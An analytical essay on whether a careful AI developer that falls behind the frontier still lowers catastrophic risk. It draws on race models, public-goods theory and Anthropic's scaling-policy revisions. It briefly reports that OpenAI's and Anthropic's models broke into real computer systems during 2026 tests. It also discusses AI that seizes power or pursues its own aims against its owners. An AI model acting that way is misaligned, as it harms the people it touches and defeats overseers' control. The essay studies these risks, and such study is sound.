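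The estimate is uncertain. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

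Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even a careful developer that trails the leader can't copy methods the leader keeps secret.

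A careful developer that has fallen behind may not know how far behind it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

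Marram's case shows what a difference in speed would do. Suppose Marram is a year behind and the leaders now improve at twice the old pace. Marram improves at only one and a half times the old pace, because its weaker models help its engineers less. Let one point stand for a month of progress at the old pace, with the leaders starting at 100 and Marram at 88.

| Months from now | Leaders' points | Marram's points | Gap in points | Marram's lag in months |
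| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 88 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 124 | 106 | 18 | 9 |
| 24 | 148 | 124 | 24 | 12 |
| 36 | 172 | 142 | 30 | 15 |

The gap in points grows by six every year. The lag in months, which is the time since the leaders were where Marram is now, shrinks at first. After a year Marram has 106 points, which the leaders reached nine months earlier. Its managers could truthfully announce that they had cut the lag by three months, although the gap in points had grown. After two years the lag is 12 months again, but the gap has doubled to 24 points. If Marram had doubled its pace too, the gap would have stayed at 12 points and the lag would have settled at six months.

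The speeds in this example are invented, and the real difference could be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used an existing forecasting model to estimate the effect of waiting periods like Anthropic's. They found that waiting 14 days before using each new model for research would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The effect was modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Marram's engineers, though, would be using a model that was a year behind, not two weeks.

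They could buy access to the leaders' models, which would narrow the difference in speed. Marram's smaller supply of chips might also hurt it less than expected. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses a smaller share of its progress. But Marram could buy only what the leaders chose to sell, and the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic came with models that were not for sale. If the leaders kept their best models to themselves for longer, Marram would have weaker tools and less to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates a lag about twice as long for Chinese developers in a similar position who cannot follow American work.

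## How catastrophic risk depends on which developers lead

Marram's one-year lag could slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe, slightly lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the risks from separate companies combine. If only the leading company's system can cause a catastrophe, a careful company that has fallen behind hardly affects the risk. If any powerful system can cause one, each company that stops building such systems reduces the risk somewhat, unless another company takes its place.

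### How separate efforts combine

The same problem arises in the economics of public goods, which are benefits, such as clean air, that everyone shares whether or not they helped to pay for them. Economists had traditionally assumed that the total amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) treated this as only one possible rule.

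Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* describes Anarchia, a low-lying island that Hirshleifer imagined. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule because the smallest contribution sets everyone's protection. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. This rule tends to apply when a community needs one crucial success and anybody might achieve it, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine during an epidemic.

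The rule also affects how much people contribute. On the island, nobody can leave the work to the neighbours, because they can't make up for a missing dyke. In an epidemic, each laboratory may hope that another will pay for the search. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall short of what the community needs by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under best-shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found strong experimental support for these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

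With AI, each developer contributes precautions, and the shared benefit is avoiding a catastrophe. A *weakest-link risk* is one whose size depends only on the least careful participant.

### Four developers

Suppose Marram is still level with three rivals at the frontier. Marram has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each rival has a 10% chance. These numbers are invented to compare the rules and are not forecasts. The table gives the total risk if Marram stays at the frontier, if it retreats to serving its hospital and bank customers and nobody replaces it, and if it retreats and an ordinary developer with a 10% risk replaces it. Once Marram has retreated, its own models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

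| Whose care decides the risk | Marram stays | Marram retreats, no replacement | Marram retreats, ordinary replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the first to build | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Every frontier developer, separately | 28.6% | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| The least careful | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The most careful | 2% | 2% if its work still protects everyone, otherwise 10% | 2% if its work still protects everyone, otherwise 10% |

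### When only the first to build counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. The losers' precautions have no effect on that outcome.

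If Marram and its rivals are equally likely to be first, the total risk is the average of the four developers' risks, (2 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 8%. Without Marram it is 10%. Marram lowers the risk by two percentage points only because it has a one-in-four chance of being first. If that chance fell to 5%, the total would be 9.6%. For a company a year behind, the total might be close to 10%, however much revenue it earned from hospitals.

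A trailing developer could still win if the technology developed in an unexpected way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, and again only the winner's safety policy matters. When there is no uncertainty about the technology, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. More uncertainty gives the laggard a better chance of winning, so its safety policy matters more. A discovery that made training much cheaper might give Marram such a chance.

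Marram could also make the race more dangerous by causing its rivals to hurry. If each rival's risk rises to *r* per cent, the total risk with Marram is (2 + 3*r*) / 4 per cent, which exceeds the 10% risk without Marram once *r* passes about 12.7%. If Marram has only a 5% chance of winning, the threshold drops to about 10.4%, because Marram's lower risk then offsets less of the increase in its rivals' risk. But a company that far behind also gives its rivals less reason to hurry.

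In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and four teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the leader is 0.1 ahead, so its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If it took more care, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%, but if the fourth team withdraws instead, the chance stays at 90%.

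The teams in this model differ only in capability, and all of them will cut corners on safety if doing so benefits them. The paper doesn't cover a team that is careful on principle, but its formulas suggest what would happen. Suppose the second team will never let its safety drop below 0.8, and the leader knows it. The leader then needs only to stay ahead of the third team, so the chance of disaster is 60%, the same as if the second team had left. A careful rival close behind adds no risk here, provided the leader believes it will stay careful.

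Adding teams also makes disaster more likely, with one exception. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), where µ is the highest possible capability, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 33% with three teams and 50% with four. The exception occurs when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

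None of this applies unless one developer gains such a lasting advantage that nobody else's system could cause a catastrophe afterwards. Leads that kept growing would be evidence for such an advantage. The median lead on Epoch's index is short, which is evidence against it for now, though the index leaves out unreleased models.

### When every frontier developer is a separate danger

Suppose instead that any of the four could cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all four avoid it is 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 71.4%, so the risk is 28.6%. Adding the four risks, as the summation rule does, gives 32% because it double-counts the cases where two developers both cause a catastrophe.

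If Marram retreats and nobody takes its place, the risk falls to 27.1%, because even a careful developer adds some danger at the frontier. If an ordinary developer fills the gap, the risk rises to 34.4%. Marram does more good by staying if the chance of such a replacement is above 20%, which is the risk Marram adds divided by the risk the replacement would add.

The replacement would need researchers, chips and investors. These might be slightly harder to find if Marram had a thriving niche business, because it would still employ some of the people and use some of the chips. Marram's customers and investors might instead move to the three remaining rivals. That would leave three sources of danger rather than four, but each might become more dangerous if it used the extra money to build faster.

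*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models two cases, one in which the danger comes only from the winner and one in which it comes from every developer separately. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. If a government makes computing power cheaper for one developer by a large enough discount, the risk falls towards zero in both cases. The others can hardly compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about speed and spend heavily on safety. A small discount can instead increase the risk.

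Jensen and colleagues also compared developers with different attitudes to safety, counting a developer as safety-conscious if it believed that safety was expensive to achieve. Subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer usually reduced the risk, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more safety-conscious often increased it. A government that helped Marram partway back to the leaders might therefore do more harm than one that left it a year behind. The model doesn't allow developers to leave the race, though, so it can't show whether Marram should retreat. The results on differences between developers also depend on which rule applies.

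Independence is a strong assumption. Developers use similar training methods, and one hidden flaw in those methods might make all their systems fail together. If the four risks overlapped completely, so that Marram's system failed only when the others did, the total would be 10% whether Marram stayed, left or gave its place to another developer.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 suggest that the danger begins before any developer wins the race, since neither company had won it. Both incidents happened during tests, which may point to a shared weakness in how companies test their models. Recording the cause of each incident at every developer would show how much their risks overlap. Anthropic claims to be careful more openly than any other developer, so its incident is a reason to doubt that a careful developer's risk is only a fifth of its rivals'.

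### When the most capable system sets the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger at any moment depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety. They represent safety by a threshold that rises at a steady rate and stands for the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared. There is no danger while the most capable system is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time, and the chance never falls as the gap grows. If development pauses when the system is already above the threshold, the danger remains until safety catches up.

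In the earlier example, the leader is at 100 points and Marram is at 88. If the safety threshold is 90, Marram adds no danger. Whether it goes out of business or doubles its sales, the risk still comes from the leader being ten points above the threshold.

Marram's behaviour could still affect how long the leader is willing to wait. In one of the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the leader pauses at 100 while the threshold is at 90 and rising by half a point a month, the threshold will take 20 months to catch up. A rival that starts at 88 and advances by one point a month will take only 12, ending the pause eight months early with the threshold at 96. If the rival is content to stay behind, the leader can wait the full 20 months. On these assumptions,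 a careful developer that had been the leader's closest rival would make the world safer by no longer trying to catch up.

The model has only two firms, however, and the effect would shrink if other rivals were close behind the leader. The effect also doesn't guarantee a pause. Of these two patterns, only racing can last when the danger is low, either can last at intermediate levels, and only the one with pauses can last when the danger is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh found that pauses are harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a time, as they do with unreleased models.

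They also assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, although speeding it up is the main thing a careful developer might contribute. If Marram's research raised the rate from 0.5 to 0.6 points a month, the threshold would reach 100 in under 17 months instead of 20. Whether a developer with weaker models can do such research is disputed.

If this account is right, serious incidents should cluster around the newest models and become rarer as safeguards improve. Frequent serious harm from old models, long after better safeguards were available, would count against it.

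### When the least careful developer sets the risk

Deliberate misuse is the clearest example of a weakest-link risk, because someone who wants help making a biological weapon can try several models and use whichever one provides it. Excellent filters at three developers do little to protect anyone if a fourth has a capable model with poor filters.

In the example, the risk is 10% whether Marram stays at the frontier or leaves it. If two of its three rivals cut their risk to 5%, the total is still 10%. If Marram's replacement has a risk of 15%, the total rises to 15%. Marram's commercial success can lower the risk only by changing the conduct of the least careful developer, perhaps because that developer copies Marram or because a law makes it do the same. That developer's model must also be capable enough to be dangerous, so if it is a year behind, the danger may arrive a year later.

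An inhabitant of the island who knows that the neighbour's dyke will be low has no reason to build a higher one. A developer that considered only catastrophic risk might likewise decide that expensive filters were a waste of money. Marram has another reason to pay for them, because customers such as hospitals may want the filters for their own protection.

Brooks objects to the island example itself. Suppose two people each own half of a square island, and one wants much more protection than the other. The first can build a wall around their own land, including across the middle of the island. This takes three side-lengths of wall instead of two, but their protection no longer depends on the neighbour. The neighbour also benefits, because the middle wall covers one side of their land.

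Organizations can protect themselves against some AI dangers. A hospital can, at extra cost, protect its computers from a model that attacks them, even if that model's developer does nothing. If enough hospitals, banks and power companies did this, a cyberattack might do much less damage. A niche firm that served them would then reduce the size of a possible catastrophe without changing how anyone else built AI. But a hospital can't protect itself this way against a new disease made with AI, so the safety of its patients and everyone else would still depend on the least careful developer.

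Misuse is a weakest-link risk if, when one developer becomes stricter, the same people get the same help elsewhere. The risk then depends on the weakest filters. But if the number of dangerous requests falls across all models, the stricter developer's filters have prevented some misuse. Developers can count the requests they refuse, but they would have to share records with one another, or with the police, to learn where those users went next.

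### Defence from behind

The best-shot rule is the most favourable to a careful developer, because under it one company's work can protect everyone. In the example, the risk is 2% with Marram and 10% without it. Other developers are strongly tempted to leave such work to somebody else, so a company willing to pay for it is especially valuable. The work could be a safety method that every developer adopts, or a system that protects people from other companies' systems.

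*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether AI that does what its owners intend could stop AI that is trying to seize power. The defender must obey the law, while the attacker can break into computers, spend stolen money and deceive people. Marram, for example, could not lawfully break into a rival's data centre to stop a dangerous system, and would generally need the owner's permission or the authority of the police. But the defender may have legal money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A company that hospitals and governments already trust would have more of these advantages than most.

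Defenders also usually have more to do. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, studied a contest in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member, while the attackers are as strong as their best. The forum post similarly argues that if an attacker can take over by winning in a single field, such as biology or hacking, defenders have to succeed in every field. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present and cybersecurity as moderately favouring them, though it calls these ratings speculative.

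Defenders have a harder job still when the model they use is behind the frontier. Suppose the best model in the world first becomes able to find a certain flaw in hospital software in January. Criminals only have access to a model eight months behind, about as far as GLM-5.3 was behind Mythos at turning flaws into attacks, so they can find the flaw in September. The hospital needs two months to install a repair. A defender with a model six months behind finds the flaw in July, and the hospital finishes the repair in September, just in time. A defender relying on Marram, which is a year behind, finds it the following January. The hospital then finishes the repair in March, after six months of exposure.

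To prevent exposure, a defender must therefore trail the best model by less time than the attackers do, and the gap must be long enough to finish repairs. If the attacker has the best model, or is the best model acting on its own, the hospital is exposed for two months even when the defender's model is equally good. With Marram, it is exposed for 14 months.

Marram could shorten its delay by buying access to a leader's model and using it to look for flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. Some protections don't require the latest model. A hospital can keep copies of its records offline, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program does only what it should. These measures would still help against a stronger attacker, but each covers only part of what a hospital needs to protect.

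Researchers could use dated records to learn how far a defender can lag behind the frontier and still be useful. For each serious flaw, they could compare the months when a leading model first found it, when older models could find it, and when somebody first used it in an attack. If older models usually found flaws before attackers exploited them, trailing developers could be useful defenders. The records would be less informative about a system that planned a new kind of attack.

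### Keeping a share of the future

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers competition over a much longer period, between people whose AI does what they want and AI systems that pursue their own aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, those people, given similar resources, have an equivalent one that gains them about as much. This influence is flexible, meaning it is useful for many different goals, as money and computers are.

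The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory about symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. Christiano's looser assumption is that an equally good strategy exists, not that copying an opponent's moves is a good way to play.

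He illustrated it with people who control 99% of resources while an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could form 99 groups, each with the same share as the AI and each using its strategy, and should expect to keep 99% of the influence. By the same reasoning, if Marram's owners and customers held 5% of the world's resources when AI became extremely powerful, and their AI was safe, they would keep about 5%. A prosperous niche firm would then keep part of the future under human control, in proportion to its size, but its success would not make the other 95% any safer.

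The assumption has several weak points for a trailing developer. It covers competition for influence, but an attacker that only wants to destroy doesn't need influence. If somebody releases a deadly disease, people with safe AI can't protect themselves with an equally deadly one. A catastrophe on that scale could wipe out the 5% along with everything else.

The assumption also requires the careful side's AI to be about as good at planning and research as the leaders' AI. A safe model that is a year behind may have to work with last year's strategies. Its owners' share of resources can also shrink even if nobody attacks them. If Marram and its allies start with 10% of resources and increase them by half each year while the leaders double theirs, the group's share falls to about 4.5% after three years.

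The researcher Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments on Christiano's post. People make mistakes about what they want and may not understand a subtle plan well enough to use it, so an AI that respects its users' short-term wishes might lose to one that plans far ahead without consulting anybody. Christiano replied that he had in mind a broad wish, such as wanting the AI to make money and keep its owner in control of it. A capable system could then use everything its rivals knew about which resources would be valuable. Dai thought Christiano was using a broad sense of "short-term preferences" to argue that such AI could compete and a much narrower one to argue that it was safe. Christiano denied that this difference hid an important problem.

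Christiano did accept another danger, that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Marram's customers could do this without any catastrophe by switching to a better model from a less careful company. Dai also suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal, because it will be true only if people make it true. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, though he agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

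Researchers could test part of the assumption by giving equal money to two AI agents in a simulated economy, only one of which has to follow its owner's wishes, and measuring their shares after many rounds. A second test could give the obedient agent a model a year older than the other's. Companies' accounts offer a rougher check. If careful developers' shares of the world's chips and revenue fell steadily after they left the frontier, the assumption would be a poor guide to how much influence they were likely to keep.

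## The argument that a careful developer must keep up

Anthropic's answer to a company like Marram is that if one developer stops to make its systems safe while the others carry on, the world may end up in more danger than if nobody had stopped. It used this argument in February 2026 to explain why it was dropping a pledge to pause. The pledge had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, since September 2023.

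### The argument in four steps

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains the whole argument in one paragraph. It has four premises:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and what matters to society is the risk from all of them together.
2. If one developer paused to put protections in place, others would go on training and releasing models without strong ones.
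3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
4. The developer that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.

Anthropic concludes that a *unilateral pause*, in which one developer stops while its rivals continue, could make the world less safe, so it won't promise one unconditionally. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that wording when it revised the policy in July.

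The conclusion is modest, because a company that refuses to promise a pause in every case can still pause often and be content to finish a year behind. The claim that a careful developer *must* keep up depends on a stronger premise, that a company loses nearly all its influence once it leaves the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, goes through a list of complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. One concerns a comment, made after a White House agreement on AI, that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, the comment would mean that Marram's safety work is pointless. It goes further than Amodei, who thinks the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully.

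### From a pledge to a set of conditions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with the pledge not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. The policy listed abilities that would require stronger protections, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If a model gained such an ability before the protections were ready, Anthropic would first try stopgaps, such as blocking some answers. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

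*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment in similar terms. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

A footnote in the old pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival reached one of these levels without equivalent protections and put the world at serious risk. The reason was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. The 2026 rewrite made the reasoning behind this emergency exception the policy's starting point.

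Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ widely for the most dangerous models. One threshold covers models that could replace the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that developers protect such models well enough that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse them. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, and to advise governments on the threat. In 2025, it expected a similar threshold to require a higher standard of protection than it had at the time.

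Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a *highly capable* model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and looks likely to increase further.

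| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
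| At least one close competitor can't make that argument | No required delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the last case, which is what remains when neither commitment applies. It is the most alarming one, since several companies would have very powerful systems and at least one would be careless. Anthropic could reply that pausing does the least good there, because a rival close behind would soon release an equally capable model.

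In April the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification because the company had always been free to pause. But any company can pause, and the old pledge was valuable because it limited the company's freedom to continue.

The commitment to delay when in the lead may seldom apply, because clear evidence of a safe lead will be hard to get. Leads are usually short, and a rival may have a strong model it hasn't released. In early 2026 Anthropic believed it was several months ahead with Mythos, but it held the model back mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks, for which the policy sets no threshold. The longest delay of the year therefore seems to have been voluntary.

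The commitment to match careful competitors depends on all of them being able to show that their risk is contained. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of showing this, all four would manage it only 41% of the time. If every leading developer adopted this commitment word for word, each would have to keep up its protections if all began with strong ones, but none would have to improve if all began with weak ones. The commitment does give a rival some reason to make its protections visible.

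These conditions may soon matter. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, a range that includes the doubling in the policy. In July Anthropic specified that the actual pace of progress must double, so it is not enough for AI tools to make progress twice as fast as it would have been without them. Just before the company's stock market listing in November, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

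### Who takes over when the leader stops

The risk almost certainly depends on several developers, and Anthropic has told investors that this is also a business risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. That warning weakens the idea that careless developers would keep setting the pace, because an accident at one of them might lead governments to slow everybody down.

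If one developer stopped, its rivals would carry on to varying degrees. OpenAI's delays in 2026 were caused by its own models' behaviour, not by a rival's restraint, and Google kept releasing models through the autumn. There is no sign in this record that one developer stops because another has. But some rivals, such as the Chinese developers, would slow down because they learn from the leader.

A company can also make its rivals more likely to keep going, as the argument assumes they will, by announcing that it may do the same. When Anthropic publishes that it won't promise to stop alone, its rivals have more reason to expect it to continue, and so less reason to stop themselves.

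The claim about who would set the pace is the most doubtful. If the leader stops, the company in second place takes the lead, and that company may not be the least careful. Suppose Marram led the field and then stopped for good. Its nearest rival, which tests fairly thoroughly, finishes a model every seven months. The least careful developer takes only six months per model but starts six months behind. It gains a month with each model, so it catches up after six models, or three and a half years. Until then, a moderately careful company would set the pace.

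The careless developer would get there sooner if the new leader cut its own testing to stay ahead, as the leading team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the careless developer were already in second place, it would take over at once. So Anthropic's claim depends on a particular ranking, which outsiders could test by ranking the developers by capability and again by the quality of their protections. They would have to include Anthropic in both rankings without assuming that it was the most careful, since its own models broke into real computer systems in 2026.

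The argument also leaves out the harm a careful company may do by staying at the frontier. Amodei concedes that a leader speeds up the whole field. Suppose a company's presence at the frontier makes dangerous systems arrive three months sooner, and each extra month of preparation would have cut the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Staying then raises that chance by 1.5 points. If the company's better protections and example lower it by only one point, the company should leave, even if all four premises are true.

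Keeping up may be growing more dangerous. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Keeping up would then mean pursuing an ability that Anthropic's own policy treats as a danger threshold, because it could lead models to cross all the other thresholds very quickly. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and protect them. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability might outpace safety.

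Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a refusal to slow the frontier alone. Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators by itself, but anything more would have to apply across the industry. Yet Anthropic delayed its next training run from November to January without an agreement with anyone else. It evidently thinks a short unilateral pause can do more good than harm, so its objection must be to longer ones. It has not published an estimate of how long a pause can last before the harm outweighs the good.

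### An argument that every competitor can use

Google could point to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and conclude that it must stay ahead of both. OpenAI could cite its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence of its own caution. A Chinese developer could say that American companies are reckless and that the world needs a Chinese leader. Each might sincerely believe that it is the careful developer.

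A company can also make this argument from any position in the race. The leader can say that stopping would waste its lead, a company level with its rivals can say that stopping would put it behind, and one that is already behind can say that it has to catch up before anybody will listen to it. If a company would reach the same conclusion wherever it stood, its position can't be the reason.

The part of the argument about small contributions is especially easy for other companies to use too. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one of them. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, yet together the three create all of the danger. The old footnote about adding little to the risk has this weakness, as does any later decision based on the same comparison.

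An honest holder of the argument should therefore be able to name, in advance, the evidence that would make it stop. Several kinds would count:

- Outside reviewers find that the next company in line protects its models about as well.
- The holder's own models cause incidents as often as its rivals' models do.
- The holder has a long lead and still can't show that its newest system is safe.
- Rivals accept a binding agreement or law, so that the holder would no longer be pausing alone.

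Anthropic's commitments cover the long lead and, in part, the case in which rivals become careful, but not its own record of incidents. Under version 3.4, if the company judges the industry's total risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must publicly explain how its models and protections compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge a significant risk from its own models even if they add little to the total.

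If such a comparison plays a major part in a decision, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. These rules would make the reasoning visible, but they set no level of risk at which the company could no longer use the comparison as an excuse. The trust may also be a weak check. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it, and he thinks it looks more like a governance body than a safety body.

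Independent reviewers of the risk reports might be a better check. Anthropic requires at least one outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their disagreements. Anthropic could give them a written list of stopping conditions before each training run, so they could report whether it had kept to the list or changed it.

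### The case for stopping

Some opponents accept that careless rivals would continue but still think a careful company should stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. On this view, it hardly matters who sets the pace, because no existing company's extra care would be enough. A careful company that stays in the race adds one more developer and makes the effort to build superintelligence look responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want an international agreement that stops everyone.

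The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of new technology, published a statement condemning Anthropic for a reckless race towards recursive self-improvement. The institute's head, Max Tegmark, agrees with the criticism, which Techkoll reported on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

A more drastic proposal is for a frontier company to shut down, or to stop competing and spend everything it has on safety and on getting the others to agree. Supporters say that a company that warns of extinction but keeps building gives lawmakers a reason to doubt the warning. CBS News put Anthropic's expected value at over $1 trillion. If its owners gave that up and said why, the warning would be hard to dismiss as marketing. Similar reasoning applies to safety researchers choosing an employer, because talented recruits may help a company build faster and lend it some of their reputation.

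The milder version would leave a company much like Marram, with ageing models, loyal customers and a large research budget. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Tom's Hardware's estimate of its margins implies that it also kept more than $10 billion of its revenue from the first half of the year, before paying for research and administration. Few safety programmes have had that much money. The income would shrink, though, as customers left for better models.

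The company would also owe money to its suppliers. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to NDTV Profit, the company warns in its prospectus that revenue depends mostly on how much customers use the models, while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Anthropic ordered the chips to keep up, and now it has to keep up partly to pay for them. A company that wanted to be able to stop would have to sign smaller contracts well in advance.

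Anthropic would mainly object that if it closed, rivals would hire its staff, buy its chips and take its customers within months. If so, closing would remove one builder but strengthen the rest. Supporters of closing would answer that it is meant to have a political effect, so its success depends on whether governments respond. No company at the frontier has tried this, and lawmakers might buy from the next supplier.

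A company can close in protest only once, and the protest is strongest when the company is winning, because a leader has something to give up. If Marram shut down after falling a year behind, most people would assume that it had failed. This gives a careful developer one good reason to keep up, but only if it would really stop under some circumstances.

### Keeping up by giving up care

A company can also fail in the opposite way, by staying at the frontier but gradually dropping the precautions that justified its being there. Its influence would then be the same as any other leading developer's. The change logs in Anthropic's policy, which record what each revision removed and added, allow a partial check for this.

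| Revision | Removed or relaxed | Added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Full tests after three months of improvements to a model, now six | Written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards |
| March 2025 | Promise to design tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Separate thresholds for AI that does AI research |
| May 2025 | Protection against sophisticated insiders, under the security standard Anthropic was about to apply | None of note |
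| February 2026 | Pausing whatever rivals do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and outside review in some cases |
| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports for all staff with ordinary clearance, now for at least 200 people | Public notice when a report has redactions |

Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It said, for example, that rushing tests made them worse, and that a dishonest employee was less dangerous than thousands of outside users tricking a model. The company also added real obligations, mostly to publish and explain. But the revisions mostly replaced promises to act with promises to explain. This is less careful in one important respect, because a company can accurately describe a serious risk and go ahead anyway.

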